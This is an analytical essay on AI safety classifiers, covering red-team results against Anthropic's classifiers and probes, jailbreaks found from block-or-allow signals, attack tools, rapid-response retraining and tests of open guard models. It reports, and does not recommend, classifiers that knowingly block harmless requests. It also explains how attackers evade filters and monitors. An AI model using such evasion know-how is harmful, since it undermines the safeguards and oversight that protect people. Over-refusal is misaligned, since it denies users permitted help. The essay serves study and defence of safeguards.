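The probe also limits what an outsider can copy, because its features are the activations of a private model and nobody outside Anthropic can compute them. PDFrate's attackers knew two thirds of its features, whereas an attacker facing the probe knows none directly. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, goes further and claims that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. That may be right, but keeping a feature secret doesn't make it robust, and users can still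 see what the combined system decides.

### Is the newest system the hardest to beat?

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with paid red teamers, who tried to get eight questions answered. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Because the systems received different amounts of testing, the main comparison is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query.

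| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

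The saving in computation is large. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

The ranking by robustness is another matter, because it depends on so few successes. Suppose the first and last systems were really equally easy to beat, and treat all queries as independent. Attackers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two together. Each of these would then have had a chance of 198/(695 + 198), or about 22%, of turning up in the last system. The probability that at most one of them did is

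0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15

A gap at least this large in the newer system's favour would therefore appear by chance about one time in seven. The paper doesn't include this calculation.

Combining the three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design, and the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.045. All three judge the whole exchange, so doing so probably helps. But this grouping was chosen after the results were known, and it doesn't show which of the three is best.

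The queries also weren't independent. One person may send thousands of variations on an idea, and someone who finds one weakness can more easily find a related one. Successes therefore tend to cluster, so chance could produce even larger gaps than the calculation allows for.

The four systems also protected three different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they replaced half of the questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. These changes may well have helped the attackers, which would make the newer systems better than they look. But participants also no longer needed credits to send queries. If they therefore sent more queries per idea, the rate would fall even if the system were no harder to beat.

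Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But the minimum time for 13 successes would tend to be shorter than the time for a single success, because one of the 13 is likely to have been quick.

Universal jailbreaks are rarer still. Participants found four in the oldest system, after 27 hours on average, one in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none in the cascade or the final system. However, according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had sent that system 569,000 queries without finding one, so their failure to find one in the final system with only 198,000 queries is weak evidence about what experts could do to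 it.

The fall in refusals is also smaller than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38 points reported in 2025, a drop of 87%. But the 2025 figure is for a different classifier with a different constitution, and it was measured per conversation, while the new figure is per query. In the 2026 comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. All of these rates include any harmful requests that the systems were right to refuse.

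### What a user learns from a block

A user whose prompt is blocked learns that it crossed the boundary, but not by how much. If the system stops an answer partway, the user also sees roughly where the score crossed the threshold. Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker can find a good disguise against simple filters from a series of such verdicts, though their proofs don't cover classifiers like these. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers using only the block-or-allow signal. The attack used accounts exempt from bans, and the Institute advised companies to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

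A spammer who finds the message in the inbox knows that the disguise worked, but a language model user who gets an answer about a dangerous process still has to find out whether it is correct. Anthropic notes that the only way to do that may be to follow the instructions. In the public demonstration, an automatic grader checked the answers for participants, so their results probably overstate what an amateur could do with the same access. An expert, though, could judge many answers without a grader.

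Attacks often make the model's answers worse, too. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks related to those that had worked on the older classifiers and measured their effect on Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. Spammers face a similar problem when they disguise a message so heavily that it no longer sells anything. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that others might do less damage, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to look for them.

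### The safeguards in late 2026

Anthropic now uses safety classifiers against hacking as well as weapons, and offers its strongest model in two forms. According to Anthropic's June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards and is available only to selected organisations. When one of Fable's safeguards is triggered, an older Claude model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the requests were harmless.

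A false positive does less harm if a fallback model answers the flagged request, since the user still gets some help, so a company can set a stricter threshold. The fallback doesn't necessarily hide the classifier's decision, because a user who can tell which model replied learns as much as from an outright refusal.

Anthropic's autumn system cards, the safety reports published with its models, describe a deliberate choice to block too much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, says the classifiers will continue to stop some harmless or borderline requests because the model's greater hacking ability calls for a wider safety margin. These classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for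 Claude Opus 5.5 described a wider margin against jailbreaks as a temporary measure while the company worked on false positives. Both cards report no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. Unlike the January results, this finding doesn't include the number of successes per query, so it can't show whether the classifiers have become harder to bypass.

In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, again with what *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early tests recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says that the safeguards are just as robust. The percentages alone don't show whether blocks fell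 because the classifiers got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which would be a real improvement, or because Anthropic decided to permit more.

A risk report by Anthropic lists the classifiers as one part of a defence that also includes offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes one kind of monitoring, in use since June 2026. After each response, Claude writes a short assessment of the conversation, which the user doesn't see. The assessment can flag the conversation for investigation but can't block anything. On Fable 5, these assessments picked up 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.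 Anthropic concedes that the assessments may miss people who are trying to get around the safeguards.

Unlike a blocking classifier, hidden monitoring gives an attacker no verdict to learn from, but the user already has the answer by the time anyone looks at the conversation. It is therefore most useful against attackers who need many attempts, provided that the company acts on what it finds. Anthropic said in 2025 that outside the demonstration it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if those users had found a weakness.

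We can use the January tests to roughly estimate what action against accounts could add. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so the 198,000 queries to the final system included at least 9,900 refusals. If a company closed accounts after a hypothetical limit of 50 refusals, the same amount of testing would use up about 200 accounts. That would stop most amateurs working alone, but probably not an organised group.

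## Retraining safety classifiers, and publishing their data

Anyone who wants to test Anthropic's classifiers has to use its service, so Anthropic can count a user's failed attempts and close the account. Other developers have published the weights (the trained parameters) of their safety classifiers, the data, or both. Anyone can run a classifier with published weights on their own computer, where the developer can't see failed attempts.

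Retraining has helped safety classifiers much as it helped malware detectors. It made attacks like those in the training data much harder, and in one experiment it stopped most new variants. But several open classifiers, and probes trained on public data, did badly on harmful text from other sources. Outsiders could trace part of the problem to the training data because the data were public. Attackers probably gain more from published weights than from published data.

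### A filter for violent stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. The task stood in for settings where a single failure would be catastrophic, and they chose it because people without special training can recognise a failure.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. The group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then added attacks in three rounds of proactive training:

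1. Contractors wrote excerpts by hand that contained an injury but got a low score from the classifier. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these excerpts, and the group kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted. Human labellers found an injury in only 21% of them, so many paraphrases had probably lost it.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

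The contractors then attacked the finished classifiers, in a test similar to the re-attacks on frozen malware detectors. The table gives the average time they needed to find one new failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the three rounds | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After the three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

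Retraining roughly doubled the work needed to find a failure, which is a real gain but would do little to stop a determined attacker. In an eight-hour day, a contractor with the tool would find about 18 failures instead of 37.

An ordinary test showed neither the improvement from retraining nor the remaining weakness. Among 100,033 fresh excerpts from the original source, 2,447 contained an injury. The first classifier missed two of them, and the three retrained ones missed three, two and two. Even if retraining had halved the failure rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen only from two to one, a difference impossible to distinguish from chance. A classifier that missed fewer than one injury in a thousand on this test still failed within half an hour when someone used the tool to attack it.

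All four classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. This hardly matters for a story generator, which can replace a rejected sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. But a company that screens people's questions can't ask them to keep rewriting until one gets through. Anthropic's first prototype had the same problem, refusing 44% of ordinary traffic.

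The times also depend on who is attacking. The contractors' successes against the retrained classifiers were often borderline, such as a sentence that only implied an earlier death. Members of the research team searched in different ways and found examples that were more blatant.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, but did not succeed. Later developers, including Anthropic with its Constitutional Classifiers, have automated this step.

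### One example of each attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed in *Rapid Response* that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release. They proposed accepting that some attacks will succeed, noticing them quickly and retraining on them. This approach, reactive retraining, is difficult because the defender may have seen an attack only once.

They therefore used a language model to generate more examples. It first summarised the strategy of the observed attack, then wrote a new attack in the same style with a different request. They made 1,000 such attempts for each of six attack strategies. They used the results, together with harmless questions from users, to retrain Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta that checks prompts before they reach a language model. They then set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

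With one observed example of each strategy, retraining reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, averaged over three language models. It reduced the success rate of variants that the classifier had not been trained on by 93.6%. If the observed attack hid a request in a simple code, for example, the variant used a different one.

Most of this gain depended on the generated examples. The average success rate over both kinds of attack was 12% without them and about 1.3% with all of them. The group repeated the observed examples until both training sets were the same size, so the improvement must come from variety, not from the amount of training. This agrees with the Android experiments, where a wider range of disguises gave better protection than many similar ones. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote fixed text patterns to block, also did well against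 the same kind of attack but lost more of its effect on the variants.

The difference between a 99.6% and a 93.6% reduction matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose an attack originally works half the time. A 99.6% reduction lowers its success rate to 0.2%, and a 93.6% reduction lowers it to 3.2%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and a 96% chance in the second.

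The variants were all versions of the six strategies, so the experiment didn't test how the retrained classifier handles a new strategy. The attacks also came from fixed test sets, so the results don't show what an attacker could do by searching for the classifier's weaknesses. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the method may be able to design attacks around it. The refusal rate may also be slightly higher on other harmless questions, because those used in training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations.

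Rapid response also depends on detecting the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can find harmful answers after the user has received them. They add that the approach is much better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to misuse where a single answer does serious damage.

The 2024 paper presented rapid response as an alternative to robust classifiers, but it has since become an addition to them. Three of the paper's five authors later worked on Constitutional Classifiers++, and Anthropic now lists rapid response among its defences.

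### What developers have made public

"Open" can mean several things for a safety classifier, and they help an attacker to different degrees.

| Project | Weights | Data | Rules for what counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury classifier (Redwood Research) | Public | Public | Any new physical injury to a character |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Public, 7 billion parameters | Public, as WildGuardMix | Expressed through the labels |
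| Aegis 2.0 (NVIDIA) | Aegis 2.0 is a dataset, not a classifier | Public | Public list of categories |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Public, 20 and 120 billion parameters | Not part of an open-weight release | Written by whoever uses it |

*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight model that classifies content according to a policy. The user supplies that policy as text. For example, when *CourtGuard* (2026) compared safety classifiers, it gave the 20-billion-parameter version a set of written policies along with each prompt and answer. An operator can change the rules by editing the policy text, without retraining the model.

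An attacker may have the whole model but not the policy a particular company has written for it. Like Anthropic's constitution, the policy is easy to replace, but users can learn roughly what it forbids by asking.

If a company runs the published version of WildGuard unchanged, an attacker can download it and test every disguise before using it. WildGuardMix then adds little, because the attacker doesn't need to build a copy. The data matter more if a company uses WildGuardMix or Aegis 2.0 to train a classifier that it keeps private. The attacker is then in roughly the same position as the website owner who had the blacklists but not the filter. The attacker must still guess which language model the company started from and what other examples it added, and Alecci and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong guess could make the disguises much less likely to work.

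### Testing the open classifiers on new prompts

WildGuard's developers reported that it lowered the share of successful attacks on a language model from 80% to 2.4%. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested WildGuard and nine other open classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts gave a professional reason for a harmful request, such as research or company business.

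Young reports accuracy over all prompts, harmful and harmless, and concludes that the classifiers do much worse on new ones. But 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, and only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A classifier that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much higher on the public set, even if it misses the same share of harmful prompts in both. The last two columns of the table correct for this. Their figures are calculated from the paper's totals and don't appear in the paper itself. They are ranges because the totals don't show how many of the 10 new harmless prompts each classifier got right.

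| Classifier | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

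WildGuard and Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, catching most of those in the public set but fewer than half of those in the new one. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts.

The correction also weakens Young's suggestion that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice where new attacks are likely. The model caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set, but failed to pass a third of the harmless ones. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's classifier did the same in nearly 14%. Young attributes this to how the models were made: developers retrained general assistants to classify prompts.

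Young suggests that some developers may have trained on the public test prompts, but grants that the results can't prove it. The new prompts may be of a different and harder kind. It is also debatable whether a classifier should block some of them. In one published example, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the company's supplier database. Either a fraudster or a real supplier might ask that, and a classifier with no information about the company can hardly tell them apart. Part of the low detection rate may therefore reflect disagreement about what to block.

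### Probes that recognise a style

Anthropic expects a model's activations, which its linear probe takes as input, to be harder to manipulate than the model's output. But Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *False Sense of Security* that a probe can end up learning little more than the style of its training examples.

They trained probes on seven open language models, each time using one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. Each probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models, first on held-out examples from the training collections and then on three other collections.

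| Harmful training collection | Same collections | Other harmless prompts (Dolly) | Other harmful prompts (HarmBench) | Other harmful prompts (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

A probe that looked almost perfect on familiar data could miss every harmful request in another collection. It usually classified unfamiliar requests as harmless, which is the more dangerous mistake for a safety classifier.

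Three further tests help explain what the probes had learned. First, a naive Bayes classifier that used only words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on data similar to their training data. Second, the group replaced the harmful words in the requests but kept the sentence structure, changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread, for example. The probes still classified 63–92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When the group rephrased the same requests, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. Third, the probes flagged 40–80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

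The language models themselves did much better. When the group asked three of them whether requests were harmful, they classified between 96.5% and 100% correctly in four collections. The models had the knowledge needed to recognise harmful requests, but the probes had learned an easier rule based on style. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, style was a useful feature but not a robust one.

Wang and colleagues' training data could be a simpler explanation for the weakness, which they conclude is inherent in probing. They used at most 500 examples from each collection, and the harmful and harmless collections differed in style as well as content, so a probe could rely on style without being penalised. Anthropic's constitution specifies harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and its final system combines the probe with a separate classifier. The study therefore shows how probes can fail,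 but not that Anthropic's fail in the same way, and outsiders can't repeat the bread test on Anthropic's probe because it reads a private model.

### What more training data buys

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built training data in which style reveals much less about the label. Their examples come in minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. For example, they pair a harmful request for a printer that makes passable twenty-pound notes at home with a harmless request for one that makes passable stage money. They made six such datasets, each with up to a million labelled examples, for tasks that include recognising false statements, harmful requests and jailbreaks. They trained probes on 20 open language models of different sizes.

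They measure a probe's error as 1 minus the AUC, so a perfect probe has an error of 0 and guessing gives 0.5. With plenty of labels, the error settles at a floor that depends on the size of the language model:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. With D labels, the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + D√N)

The final fraction is the share of the gap between the error from guessing and the error floor that remains. For a Constitutional Classifiers++-type probe applied to false statements in Qwen2.5 models, the fitted values are A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. They give the following errors for two round model sizes.

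| Training labels | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 10,000 more than halves the error, but increasing it from 100,000 to a million barely changes the error. A probe on the larger model does better with 10,000 labels than a probe on the smaller one with a million. These values are approximate, since the formula's predictions differed from the measurements by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at worst. The other tasks and model families follow the same formulas with different constants.

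The number of labels also affects which kind of probe is best. On a model with 32 billion parameters, a simple probe that reads only the last token did better when there were fewer than about 9,100 labels. Above that, the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe did better because it reads every layer at every token and has far more weights to fit.

Both formulas describe errors on test data built in the same way as the training data. In the jailbreak dataset, each request is inside one of 261 wrappers, which are texts or codes that attackers have used to get past safeguards. Wu and Wei keep test requests out of the training set, but training and test requests share the same wrappers. The results therefore show how well a probe recognises new requests in familiar wrappers, but not how well it handles new wrappers or an attacker who searches for them. More labels of the same kind probably wouldn't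 have stopped the website filters trained on F1 from failing on F2.

Even minimal pairs contain some clues to which side is harmful. At first, pairs with the word "never" only on the harmful side outnumbered pairs with it only on the harmless side by 13,896. A round of corrections reduced the difference to 7,377. A separate check flagged the labels in about 5% of pairs as doubtful, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear.

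### Who gains from published training data

The best-documented benefit of publishing training data is that outsiders can find its faults. Wu and Wei examined 26 public safety datasets and could run a simple word-based classifier on 14 of them. Its AUC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14, so the words alone were enough to predict many of the labels. A safety classifier trained on such data can score well without learning what makes a request harmful. Outsiders can't run this check on a private dataset. Publication could also help settle the question Young left open, since anyone can search WildGuardMix for the public test prompts.

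Attackers can read these findings too, and if they learn that a classifier relies on typical wording, they will know to avoid that wording. But someone with the weights could discover the same weakness by trial and error, so keeping the data private would mainly slow down the people who want to fix the classifier.

Publishing the data also saves other developers a great deal of work. Wu and Wei drew the requests for their harmful-request dataset from 31 public sources, including WildGuardMix, which yielded about 15,000 pairs, and Aegis 2.0, which yielded about 18,000. Aegis 2.0 also supplied a sixth of the examples in a second dataset, about whether a text breaks a given rule. But reuse spreads mistakes too. Of the Aegis 2.0 examples in the second dataset, people had labelled only 43%, language models had labelled 31%, and the remaining 26% were synthetic refusals.

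The transfer experiments suggest that classifiers trained on the same sources may also share weaknesses. In Young's tests, 291 of the 1,445 prompts were misclassified by at least seven of the ten classifiers. Shared training data could explain this, but so could doubtful labels or prompts that are hard for any classifier.

Faster repair of a classifier is a weaker argument for publishing its original training data. Peng and colleagues retrained Llama Guard 2 from its public weights on a few observed attacks, generated variations of those attacks, and harmless questions. They didn't need the data Meta had used to train it. Their result supports sharing weights and newly observed attacks, so that each operator can retrain without waiting for the original developer.

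The main argument against openness is that attackers can test as many disguised inputs as they like offline, without the account suspensions that made blocked queries so expensive for spammers. The closest measurement of this advantage for a safety classifier comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who gave contractors a tool that used the classifier's internals to show which words affected its score. The tool cut the time to find a failure by 35% on the original classifier and 41% on the retrained one. These figures probably understate the value of having the weights, because contractors without the tool could also see the score of every attempt.

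There is much less evidence about attackers who have only the data. None of these studies compares such an attacker with one who has nothing. Against PDFrate, the training set helped the attacker more in predicting which files would evade detection than in lowering their scores. A private safety classifier trained on public data might be harder to copy than PDFrate, because the attacker would have to guess more about how the developer built it.

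Attackers can also use published attack examples to learn which attacks the defender has prepared for. This could help them if the classifier performs poorly on other attacks, as the hardened Android detectors did when attackers used new code fragments. Young withheld the detailed attack templates for a similar reason, and notified the organisations whose classifiers had failed. But without the full set of prompts, other researchers can't check how many of the labels are as debatable as the one about the supplier.

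Developers can reduce the risk by publishing older data and continuing to retrain in private. Ziegler and colleagues found that their final classifier held up well against attacks that contractors had made for earlier versions, so many attacks developed on an old public version would fail against a privately retrained one. However, attacks made for the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions. An operator who keeps running an old public version is therefore exposed to attacks developed against both that version and its successors.
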